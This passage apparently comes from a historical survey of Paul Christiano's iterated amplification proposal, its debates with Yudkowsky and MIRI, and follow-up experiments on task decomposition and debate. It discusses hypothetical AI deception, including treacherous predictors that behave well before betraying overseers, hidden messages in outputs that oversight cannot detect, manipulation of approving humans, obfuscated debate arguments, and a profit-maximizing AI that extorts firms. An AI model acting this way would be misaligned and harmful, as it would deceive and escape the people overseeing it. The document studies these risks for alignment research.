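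One of Cotra's readers therefore thought that only the imitation version was safe, and asked for the two versions to have separate names. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, later analyzed them as separate proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). However, the imitation version's safety depends on the copy being faithful in situations that training did not cover.

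Imitation, the safer kind of distillation, may also produce a less capable system. In 2016, Christiano guessed that a version of HCH built by maximizing a person's ratings could probably be as capable as the underlying learning algorithm, but that a version built by predicting a person's answers probably could not.

Another reader worried that an agent rewarded for reasonable actions would arrange situations in which it could act reasonably, like a villain who creates a public threat to be seen defeating it. If an agent maximizes its total score over many steps, staging a threat can raise that total. But ALBA's agents maximize only the feedback on their current action, and staging the threat would get a bad rating.

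### The inductive argument

The case for safety works like a mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every number by proving it for the first and showing that it carries over from each number to the next. If A[0] is aligned, and each round turns an aligned agent into another aligned agent, then A[*n*] is aligned for every *n*, however capable it becomes. H therefore only has to make one step safe and repeat it, without ever checking the final system directly.

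For the argument to deliver a system that is both aligned and highly capable, all of the following must hold:

- The starting agent is aligned, or is so weak that H can safely ignore it.
- Amplification preserves alignment. When H combines many aligned copies, the group must not start working toward something H doesn't want.
- Distillation preserves alignment. Training on an aligned group must produce an agent that is aligned even on inputs that never came up in training.
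- Each amplification adds more ability than the next distillation loses.
- Some people can keep amplifying indefinitely. Given enough time, memory and helpers as intelligent as themselves, they must be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

Cotra says the two preservation conditions and the condition about people are probably necessary but not sufficient. The nonprofit Ought was gathering evidence on amplification with human volunteers.

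The argument works only if each round preserves alignment almost perfectly or later rounds can repair the errors of earlier ones. If each round had a hypothetical 99% chance of preserving alignment, independent of the others, and no later round repaired a failure, the chance that the agent was still aligned after 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, doubted that "preserving alignment" had a definite meaning. In *ALBA* (2017) he called the proposal good in practice but flawed in principle, because one can't say whether an agent is aligned without saying how capable it is. A reward might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances but stop matching it in unusual ones that a stronger agent could create. He later gave the example of a spam filter that serves its users well as long as it can't influence who sends them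 messages.

He also restated the inductive step with this in mind. It may be possible to show that if A[*n*] is aligned on its tasks with the options it has, then A[*n*+1] is aligned on the same tasks with the same options. But A[*n*+1] will get harder tasks and have more options, and the induction needs it to be aligned on those too.

Christiano agreed that his abstractions might make no sense, and that this was a likely place for his whole approach to fail. Still, he thought "aligned at a given capacity" had at least a superficially plausible meaning. He wanted each agent to pass on corrigibility, rather than a finished list of human values, so that H could correct small errors in later rounds. Armstrong had repeatedly tried and failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work, for reasons that seemed fundamental to him.

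### Prosaic alignment and the price of safety

Amplification was meant to align AI built with methods much like existing ones. In November 2016 Christiano argued that people might build AI as capable as humans by using such methods with more computing power, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI, and the attempt to make it safe is called prosaic alignment.

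Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10%, which he thought was high enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. If prosaic AI was possible, he saw a significant chance that it would reach roughly human level within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if powerful AI came within 15 years than if it came later.

In his example, engineers train an AI to run a company and maximize its profits. It sells cheaper goods than its rivals, but it also influences governments and extorts other firms. The shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and the source of its reward. Engineers knew how to train an AI toward an easily measured quantity such as profit, but nobody knew how to train one to represent what the shareholders wanted.

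Christiano thought a society that agreed to use only weak or closely supervised AI systems would probably survive, but with a significant risk of disaster that he was unwilling to accept. Anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the unrestricted systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could quickly overtake a careful majority. A safe AI that ran at a tenth of the speed might serve its owner well but do little to reduce this danger. In a 2018 interview he said competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, since people who could opt out of the race could take as long as they liked.

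This is why Christiano set the standard of competitiveness so high. In his 2017 slides, he calls the AI that people would otherwise build the "benchmark" and treats each possible benchmark as a different problem. In an online discussion, he said that for each one he wanted a recipe for turning the hardware, algorithms and other products of an AI research program into an AI competitive with whatever the program would have built. The extra safety work should grow more slowly than the program, so that a program ten times as large would need less than ten times as much of it.

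Christiano did not expect to succeed in every case. One hard case was an algorithm that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation they would rate highest. He thought this "could well be an insurmountable obstruction", which would make his most ambitious goal impossible. But he also thought that clearly showing that a research program was dangerous could persuade people to treat it with care.

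Amplification ends with an ordinary trained model, A[*n*], and Cotra saw no reason why it should run more slowly than another model of its size. She left open whether the training would be affordable. Hubinger later made the same distinction, dividing competitiveness into how much a system costs to train and how well it performs afterwards.

### MIRI's alternative

Some MIRI researchers thought that nobody could align prosaic AI. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because this means ruling out every method anyone might think of. If they were right, he wanted strong evidence of it, because the world would then have to rely on political agreements to prevent a catastrophe.

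MIRI's February 2017 newsletter pointed readers to an account of why the institute and Christiano were pursuing different research directions, and to Taylor's explanation of MIRI's side. She distinguished the reasoning that a system's designers understand from the further reasoning it gives rise to. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, engineers understood the tree search and the rule for adjusting the network, but not the algorithm the network used to favor a particular move. MIRI wanted the important reasoning in a powerful AI to be the kind designers understand, because engineers can't inspect reasoning inside a network to see what goal it serves.

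This matters for the inductive argument because each distillation produces another opaque network, and a person who can't see how it reasons has to infer from its behavior whether alignment survived. Christiano hoped that a group of slightly weaker, already trusted copies could help H look inside the new network. MIRI's plan would have avoided the problem by using a design whose reasoning people understood from the start, but no such design existed in 2017.

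Yudkowsky's approach also avoided the demand for competitiveness, because the task-directed AI he favored on Arbital could be worse than its rivals at almost everything, as long as it could make a pivotal act possible. But this required a careful project to be ahead and to use its lead well. Christiano preferred to make safe AI competitive rather than count on a single project gaining that much power.

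### Dewey's comparison

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 he published an assessment of MIRI's "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories were incomplete and that mistakes in designing a powerful AI could do serious harm, but he was less persuaded that completing the theories would prevent those mistakes. He thought that if an approach like Christiano's succeeded, MIRI's research would have little to add.

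In the comments, Christiano considered the objection that his approach looked better partly because fewer people had criticized it. He agreed that further discussion would turn up more problems. But his ideas were also easier to criticize, since he was already writing code and MIRI was not at that stage. He then argued that MIRI would meet many of the same problems:

- MIRI's idealized methods of prediction can be unreliable in the same way as machine learning. One of them, Solomonoff induction, weighs every hypothesis that a computer program could express and favors the simplest. A hypothesis that has predicted well so far may still fail disastrously in a new situation, just as a neural network may.
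- Both approaches have to break thinking into small steps. Amplification needs steps that a person can carry out, while MIRI needs steps that programmers can write down, such as a single logical deduction.
- Both need to say what it means for people to reflect on their values. Critics had attacked Christiano's definitions. He thought Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, had escaped similar attacks only because it was too vague.

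He concluded that researchers should prioritize the difficulties common to both approaches over problems, such as decision theory, that only MIRI's approach had to solve.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned both programs, accepted the point about values but not the claim that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve amplification. The best method under MIRI's theory might be to search for the action that scores highest on the agent's utility function. That would not help H, who doesn't have a utility function and can't write one down. Dai also thought MIRI had an advantage in the competition with unsafe AI, because if its theory led to a better way of building AI, other researchers might adopt the safe design for its performance. Another commenter recalled that Soares had compared this hope to Judea Pearl's invention of causal diagrams, which gave researchers a new way to reason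 about cause and effect. The commenter thought it very unlikely that either program would produce such a result, and expected safe AI to remain much weaker than unsafe AI, in which case a careful project could compete only by being the front-runner.

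## 2018: Yudkowsky's objections to amplification and Christiano's replies

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote up his reasons for doubting that amplification could work. He published the notes almost unedited, with Christiano's replies inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the plan. In earlier conversations, Christiano's answer to one objection had sometimes seemed to make another worse, and Yudkowsky could not find a version of the scheme in which all the parts worked together.

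Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them. He had been looking for such criticism in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), where he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and listed several reasons it might be. Some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. An overseer might be unable to tell what a trained system was doing, or to ensure that it would never fail catastrophically. Amplification might also require the deep understanding of thought that MIRI was looking for.

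### Good people in a system nobody understands

Yudkowsky began with a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a group of aligned agents is not automatically aligned. He illustrated it with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English produces fluent replies to questions in Chinese by following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. Even if the whole system understands Chinese, the person does not, so if the system orders a meal in Chinese, he has no way to make it order something he likes.

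Yudkowsky thought amplification had the same structure. When he asked what a large group would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who each live for one day, pass around one another's phone numbers, and have no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". A person's good intentions normally guide only what that person understands. If the group understands something that no member does, it isn't obvious how the members' good intentions could affect the way the group uses that understanding.

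Yudkowsky imagined smart workers who begin the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and are then gone. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error (how quickly its slope changes) without computing the full table of second derivatives. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. He thought the workers could succeed only by following the steps of a program they did not understand, like a dog trained to operate a computer, and would then be unable to tell whether the method served a good or bad purpose.

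Christiano had raised a similar problem in 2016, when he asked whether people who had never learned calculus could write a textbook on general relativity. Yudkowsky added that a very large group might contain a search that was smarter than the group's members and optimized for their approval. He expected that such a search would, by default, find ways to manipulate them.

Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, processes that push a system toward whatever scores well by some measure. He said he was not relying on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He wanted to build weak agents free of harmful optimization, combine them in a way that added ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned people could carry out unaligned optimization, and that amplification would fail if it had to rely on such optimization.

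This is the sort of narrower assumption Yudkowsky had asked for, but Christiano had not shown that anyone could satisfy it. One reader accused him of self-delusion for claiming to have removed the pressure toward misalignment. Christiano answered that removing it was his goal. He named three possible sources: techniques that people adopt to stay competitive but may be unable to align, ideas that spread through the group because they are good at spreading, and harmful goal-seeking that sometimes arises in the people themselves.

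The commenter eric_langlois raised a further difficulty with one version of amplification, in which each helper sees only a small part of the input so that nobody sees enough to be manipulated by it. A group that can answer general questions can probably also run any computer program, if the input encodes the program in the right way. Each helper might then carry out one harmless-looking step of an attacker's program. Langlois credited William Saunders with the point that small views may even make things worse, because no helper sees enough to notice the attack. Christiano awarded the comment a $3,000 prize for giving a reason to think that protecting the group might be harder than it looked.

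### Whether short efforts add up

Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and he wanted to settle this by experiment. He did not plan to use Hessian-free optimization as the test case, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. But he saw a good chance that people could learn to split such a task into tiny pieces without just carrying out the steps of a program they didn't understand. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about progress two years later, Christiano called it reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped".

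Readers discussed how small the pieces of a task could be. One supposed that a competent scientist would need at least a year to work out how to copy a human brain into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could do as well. The reader thought they probably could, because each might need only a day or two to learn what the others had found. But the reader doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do it safely, because ten minutes is too short to catch up. The scientists would become "human transistors", and much of the thinking would have to take place in the pattern of messages between them.

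Christiano thought people could divide knowledge as well as work. If a theory consists of two constraints on what the world is like, one person can keep track of each. He discussed two kinds of thinking that might be harder to divide:

- **Sudden insight.** A group can replace it with a brute-force search through possible solutions, but the search may turn up a proposal that fools the people who evaluate it. The group would need a secure way to evaluate proposals, and Christiano hoped that this task would be easier to divide than the original one.
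- **Skills learned through practice.** A scientist may have a skill that works only when the whole brain sees the whole problem. The group can't extract that skill piece by piece and would have to learn it again from scratch.

Another reader objected that this only moved the alignment problem into the strategy for combining the pieces, where it seemed just as hard. Judging by the 2018 exchange, the objection is fair, because Christiano could explain why some tasks should be divisible, but his argument required nearly every important task to be divisible.

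### A Go program with no outside score

Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo worked for reasons that don't apply to amplification. Engineers understand the tree search that improves the program's moves, and the rules of Go determine who has won, which keeps the program aimed at winning however much it changes.

He then described a case without such a score, in which a network runs in a loop and chooses somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs. Engineers train another network to jump straight to the internal state the first would reach after 100 steps. They run the loop from there for another 200 steps, train a network to jump to that state, and so on. If the original network stops improving after a while, the procedure only brings it to its limit faster. Nothing measures whether its play is still getting better except the network's own evaluation.

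A person who consults copies of himself about economic policy is in a similar position. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as he likes. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each had only a short time to think.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. He believed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could "do nice things". But Christiano had limited each simulated person to a day, because training needs many examples and it would cost too much to have people work for a month on each one. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the realistic version also started with agents less intelligent than the average human. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the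 wheel.

Christiano's answer therefore depends on whether many short efforts can add up to a long one, which was already in dispute. A reader of *Prize for probable problems* suggested using AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself to play Go, to test for a related weakness. A fixed rule judges AlphaZero's games based on the whole board and never makes a mistake. Researchers could replace this rule with a judge whose goal was still to win but that the program could influence, and see whether training became unstable.

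### X and only X

Yudkowsky next objected that it is harder to check that a system does nothing beyond what people asked for than to check that it does what they asked. Suppose engineers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test a program by running it on scrambled cubes and counting the moves, but the program might also manipulate the computer's memory so that the hardware sends out mobile phone signals. The engineers can reward the AI for X, solving the cube, but they have no simple score for "X and only X", which would also rule out every harmful side effect they had not thought of.

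A careless team can train on the score for X and accept the result, but a careful team has to solve new basic problems first. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a safe project.

Exact imitation of a person would protect against this problem, but training an agent to earn approval would not. If the AI writes exactly the program a trustworthy programmer would have written, the program contains no hidden transmitter unless the programmer would have put one in. Yudkowsky considered this use of exact imitation the most interesting idea in amplification and said it was why he remained excited about Christiano's thinking.

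Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would work but thought it implausible, and his plan did not depend on it. He also described the problem differently, saying that training an agent to score well on X optimizes it only for X, but may produce an agent that itself pursues Y and whose actions then serve both. He hoped that a smarter overseer could examine the agent's thinking closely enough to recognize an action chosen for a harmful Y, which he called informed oversight. He also hoped that researchers would look for situations in which the agent was likely to behave badly, or for proof that there were none.

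### Informed oversight

Informed oversight is difficult because an overseer may be more intelligent than the agent it supervises and still misjudge that agent's output. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that supervises a weaker agent A. A produces an output *y*, and B gives it a reward B(*y*). B actually cares about a quantity U(*y*). If B(*y*) is as good an estimate of U(*y*) as A could make, then A maximizes U by maximizing its reward. But while choosing *y*, A may have thought of something that B has not.

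For example, suppose A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and gives B only part of its answer. B wants to know whether those numbers belong to a complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds will not match A's numbers. In another example, A produces pictures of cats, and B wants pictures with no hidden messages. If B can't tell whether a picture contains a message, it has to give the same reward either way, so A has no reason to leave the messages out.

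A commenter on the page pointed out that A can prove its Sudoku numbers are good by showing the rest of the solution, and B can reward it for doing so, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program presents the second, harder kind of problem, because the engineers want to know that something is absent.

One option on the page is to let B see A's thoughts as well as its output, but this requires B to understand how A's mind is organized. Christiano suggested training the agent together with a second agent that explains the first one's actions, with the two sharing part of a network. The second agent would then have access to much of what the first knows, but would still need an incentive to report it truthfully.

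Christiano had three techniques in mind for the second part of his answer. In adversarial training, one system searches for inputs that would make another fail catastrophically, and engineers train the second system on the inputs it finds. In verification, engineers try to prove that no such input exists, which requires a usable definition of catastrophe. The third technique is to try to read the system's reasoning directly. Christiano was somewhat hopeful because deliberate harm requires intelligence, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of a network that do something useful during training. Researchers might therefore find the danger by watching those parts at work.

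Christiano considered informed oversight and reliable worst-case behavior hard problems, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He told Yudkowsky that if someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

This reply makes the scheme more demanding than the imitation version that attracted Yudkowsky, because the overseer has to be smarter than the agent it examines. Christiano expected amplification to provide this overseer. Each round therefore needs trustworthy agents from the previous round, and one agent with a well-hidden purpose could compromise the oversight of every later agent.

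### It is harder to imitate a person than to outperform one

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to imitate people accurately would already be dangerous. Imitating the nineteenth-century Go master Shuusaku well enough to fool a scholar takes more ability than beating him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could pass for a human under any test would need all the relevant human abilities as well as its own, and would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth.

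If so, the plan begins with a superintelligence that nobody has aligned. Amplification can't supply that superintelligence, because it needs the imitator before it can start. There might also be a dangerous delay between the first AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and the first one able to imitate people this well. Yudkowsky asked why engineers, if they had some other way to make such a powerful AI imitate faithfully, wouldn't use that method to align a powerful AI directly.

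A less exact imitation might not need as powerful an AI, but then it matters what kind of errors the imitation makes. Yudkowsky was willing to trust an agent that behaved exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, if engineers somehow knew that this was the only difference. He had much less faith in an agent whose outputs were close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, because a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes. Requiring that people be unable to tell the imitation from a human would not protect against harms that people could not detect.

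He applied this to what he took to be the realistic plan, in which an AI imitates people with an IQ of 90 for a day, accurately enough that the imitations stay sensible and decent while working inside a strange bureaucracy. He argued that such an AI must be able to represent minds of roughly that complexity, and he thought it could also hide a lot from its overseers. In later rounds, it would have to imitate whole groups of such people.

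Christiano agreed that exact imitation was too much to require. He expected his imitators to "mess up all over the place", and wanted a design that would keep them aligned even if they were much less intelligent than a person. Amplification would have to make up for their mistakes, and informed oversight and worst-case training would have to keep them from pursuing harmful aims.

In the comments, he also questioned the assumption that a weak overseer would face a superintelligence. Before people build an extremely intelligent AI, they can build a slightly less intelligent one and use it to supervise the next one's training. Even if amplification failed to produce an overseer smarter than the agent, the overseer could be nearly as smart. Such an overseer would make deception harder only if the slightly weaker AI were trustworthy.

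Another commenter raised the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky had used to argue that training would not give an AI the intended goal. Christiano thought the comparison showed that the problem exists but not much about how hard it is, because evolution did nothing to avoid it. Engineers, by contrast, can test an AI in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions. He also thought it would be easier to train an AI to accept correction than to give it one precise goal, much as it is easier to breed an animal for docility than for devotion to a complicated cause. He saw a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

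One commenter recalled asking Christiano whether any reasonable training could prepare well-meaning humans to help aliens carry out a pivotal act without causing a catastrophe. Christiano thought so. The commenter had been doubtful, because people might need to know countless details of alien life, but later became more optimistic because there are not very many ways to destroy a civilization and most are easy to recognize. This supports Christiano's view that an assistant need not copy anyone's values exactly. But the humans in this thought experiment are already trying to help, and Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce an AI that was trying to help.

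Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since defended imitation more directly, arguing in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six opposing arguments, including two from Yudkowsky and one that Christiano made in 2016. Most of the six concern the possibility that some part of the imitator might develop harmful aims of its own. If they are right, an imitator can be very capable without being as dangerous as Yudkowsky feared. Their conclusion does not extend to agents trained to maximize approval, which Christiano thought he might need to keep up with unsafe AI.

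### Catching dishonest predictors

Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a way of getting faithful imitation from AIs that nobody trusts. Engineers train a million predictors, diverse enough that at least one aims only to predict people accurately. When the predictions differ enough, the engineers ask a real person and discard the predictors that were wrong. A dishonest predictor might behave well for years before misbehaving, but its prediction would then differ from the honest one's, and the engineers could pause the system and check.

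Yudkowsky tried to calculate how many checks this would take. He supposed that the people in a large group send one another a quadrillion messages, and that an attacker could corrupt the result by changing any one of a billion of them. A dishonest predictor would then need to give false messages only a small share of its probability, which he put at one millionth. That leaves each genuine message with 0.999999 times the probability an honest predictor would assign it.

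Each check against a real person multiplies the dishonest predictor's odds, relative to an honest one, by that factor. After a million checks, its odds have fallen by

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.37,

where *e* is about 2.718. In other words, a million checks favor the honest predictor by less than three to one. The evidence builds up as follows, if each check requires one person to think for a day:

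| Checks | Odds in favor of the honest predictor | Years of human thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 to 1 | 2,700 |
| 3 million | 20 to 1 | 8,200 |
| 7 million | 1,100 to 1 | 19,000 |
| 14 million | 1.2 million to 1 | 38,000 |

Seven million checks would be enough for odds of about 1,000 to 1 against a single dishonest predictor. But if there are a million predictors, some can bet differently on chance events, and about a thousand will gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck. Yudkowsky therefore raised the figure to 14 million, and suspected that engineers would need that many checks for each bad predictor. He also did not see how they could compare the predictors' probabilities for every possible message, since no real computer could list all the messages.

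Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of checks per bad predictor would be enough, whereas Yudkowsky had put the number in the millions. Christiano called this a tricky math problem and did not find it very scary compared with the others. But he had already given up on the most practical version of the idea, an "implicit ensemble" in which one network represents many predictors at once. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, he said this was partly because people at MIRI had persuaded him that an honest predictor might need a considerably longer description than a dishonest one, in which case a search would find many dishonest predictors for each honest one.

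*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) returned to the question, describing an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person it is imitating and asks the person for help when those models disagree. The paper proves that the imitator asks for help less often over time, assuming the true model is among those it considers. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen presented the result as a way to limit what a hostile model inside the imitator could do.

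In reply, Christiano described a difficult case. Suppose an imitator has N models of a person, only one of them correct, and has to make N dangerous decisions. For each decision, one model's prediction differs from all the others'. Once, that model is the correct one, and the action the others predict would be catastrophic. Every other time, that model is wrong. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask the person all N times.

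Vanessa Kosoy then sketched a method for a simple case in which the person always chooses between two actions and never acts at random. Each model has a weight, its probability before any evidence. The hostile models have a total weight of at most ε, and the correct model has a weight of at least δ. If the models that predict one action outweigh the others by more than ε, the hostile models cannot have decided the outcome, so the imitator takes that action. It also acts when all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it asks the person and discards every model that was wrong.

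At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is down to about ε, each question removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The total number of questions is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If the hostile models weigh at most 0.1 and the correct one weighs 0.001, this comes to a little over a hundred questions. Christiano agreed that Kosoy had settled the case of a person who never acts at random. Kosoy's result fits Christiano's 2018 guess, since each of the later questions eliminates at least one model. The result does not cover Yudkowsky's example, in which the dishonest predictor shifts its probabilities only slightly. Christiano expected a similar method to work there, but to need a number of questions closer to the square of ε/δ.

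The ratio ε/δ could still be enormous. Each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight, so if the honest model needs 100 more bits than a treacherous one, the ratio is about 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly a million trillion trillion. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was at least that large, and believed Yudkowsky agreed. For models a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits would not be surprising. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to betray people. Christiano answered that a short program can sometimes produce a longer one and then run it, so the part of a treacherous model that works out the truth need not be shorter than the whole model.

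### What Yudkowsky would have accepted

Yudkowsky also objected that running all million predictors would make the system about a million times slower than running one, and he did not think any project could have that large a lead over its rivals. He would have accepted a slowdown closer to a factor of 20. Christiano agreed that a factor of a million was hopeless and considered even a factor of 10 "almost totally doomed". His limit was stricter because he wanted safe AI to be competitive, whereas Yudkowsky needed only one careful project with a lead.

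Yudkowsky summed up his objections as a list of things he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification. He used D for the amount of error the scheme allows. A D-imitation copies a person with that much error. A DD-imitation copies, again with that much error, a group made up of D-imitations. His conditions were these:

- People can build AIs powerful enough to learn both kinds of imitation before some other unaligned AI ends the world.
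- The imitations reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy, despite the errors.
- A group of D-imitations is capable enough to perform a pivotal act, and the good intentions of its members actually govern what the group does. DD-imitations preserve this.
- Engineers can trust a single powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or they can combine many untrustworthy AIs in a way that produces faithful imitation.

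Yudkowsky also required any method of combining untrustworthy AIs to be practical. It could not depend on impossibly large probability tables, or on a trusted AI to judge the others unless someone could explain where that AI came from. The slowdown had to be near 20 to 1. The method also had to need few enough human examples that about 100 carefully chosen people could provide them all, and he thought finding even 100 such people was asking a lot. If it needed millions of people, someone would have to show how a mostly untrustworthy population could form a trustworthy group, and which government could run the project.

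Yudkowsky asked Christiano to discuss the technical conditions first, because he did not want the argument to look political. If Christiano had found a version that worked only under a nearly utopian world government, Yudkowsky would not have tried it, but he would have been surprised and interested in improving it. As things stood, he expected any attempt to fail if its builders used weak AIs, to kill everyone if they used a superintelligence, and never to start if they waited for enough computing power and examples.

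Christiano thought the disagreement was almost entirely technical. Needing a million people would not have ruled out the plan for him, because he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what those people would have to do. He did not address the conditions one by one, and his replies elsewhere do not show that any of them holds, but they do change what the second would require. Yudkowsky wanted imitations that preserve a person's goodness, while Christiano would have been content with assistants that avoid catastrophe and accept correction.

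### What each side conceded

Christiano repeated his view from 2017 that MIRI faced most of the same difficulties. Its researchers would also have to learn which kinds of optimization cause trouble, how to keep hostile reasoning from arising inside a system about as smart as they are, and how to get X and only X. He expected work on decision theory and similar topics to help a little, but thought it amounted to "procrastinating on the key difficulties". In his view, researchers had not yet tried to solve those difficulties directly nearly hard enough to give up on doing so. He could see MIRI's work solving them mainly if its researchers planned to avoid large-scale machine learning, and he considered doing without it a very serious handicap.

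A commenter thought this misdescribed MIRI's position. Soares expected that any aligned AI would probably combine ordinary machine learning with components that looked quite different. The commenter thought the more important disagreement was over how hard it would be to solve the central problems with 2018 machine learning methods.

Christiano had the impression that Yudkowsky considered the problems with amplification about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he did not understand why. In his own experience, progress had been steady. He agreed that the problems were difficult in that someone still had to solve them, but he did not think they resembled P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Even if they did, he did not think it was obvious that researchers should instead try to compete with Google by building an AI without large-scale machine learning.

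Yudkowsky still believed that amplification could not produce an aligned, powerful AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. But he did not hold its incompleteness against Christiano, and said he could not point to any MIRI paper that worked to align such an AI either. He considered it a rare achievement to have an idea that addressed any part of the problem directly, even if it created new difficulties, and thought Christiano's idea of trustworthy imitation might one day be vital. He continued to recommend "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use", and wished Christiano knew how to use more.

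## Experiments on the disputed assumptions, from 2018 on

Yudkowsky doubted that many short efforts could add up to a difficult piece of thinking, and Christiano proposed testing this experimentally. The first results appeared in October 2018, seven months after their exchange. The experiments tested the training loop, but with a computer program in place of a person.

### Splitting hard work into pieces

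In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained neural networks on five puzzles with exact answers. One was to find the distance from one point to another on a map of 64 points joined by one-way links. Another was to work out where a number ends up after a rule for shuffling the numbers from 1 to 64 is applied up to 64 times. A question about 64 shuffles can be split into two easier ones, by asking where the number is after 32 shuffles and then where 32 more take it.

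A program split each question into simpler ones, copies of the network answered those, and the network learned to predict the combined result without being given correct answers. At first the copies answered at random, so the network could learn only the questions that didn't depend on the copies' answers. It then moved on to harder ones. It learned all five types of puzzle almost as quickly as a network trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers needed tens of millions of solved puzzles.

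The result is relevant to Yudkowsky's objection that AlphaGo has an outside score to keep it on course and amplification does not. The amplification loop kept improving without such a score, as Christiano had expected. But the program always split the questions correctly, so right answers to the parts guaranteed a right answer to the whole. Yudkowsky had not claimed that the loop would fail in that case. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

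Ought (2020) tested a small version of the problem by asking people to judge short arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument and never the review. Judgments of the main claim alone were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judgments of one or two levels of supporting steps did better, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible by itself. This is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, because the arguments were short, Ought had already divided them into steps, and it described its analysis as exploratory.

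Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, tried a much longer task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to summarize short sections of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts without reading the whole book. The final summaries were generally sensible, and for about 5% of the books they were as good as summaries written by people.

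People could therefore supervise work without seeing the whole of it, as Christiano's plan requires. The low success rate may partly reflect the way the task was divided. Someone summarizing chapter 2 can't know which detail will matter in chapter 30, and a detail left out at one level is lost to every level above. The method of division was fixed in advance, and none of these three experiments required people to work out how to divide an unfamiliar problem, which Yudkowsky doubted they could do.

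### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, another way to strengthen an overseer. Two AIs defend opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. The person doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because each AI can point to the weakest step in the other's case. In a dispute over a company's accounts, for example, the person might only have to check a single receipt.

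In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found ways to stop several tricks, such as dodging questions or changing the meaning of an ambiguous word partway through, but they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. A fast test proves that the number has factors, but no practical method is known for finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues as follows:

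1. There is no prime factor below some number X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. If the debate moves to the first claim, the dishonest debater divides that range in two and does the same again. If the full argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, because a dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

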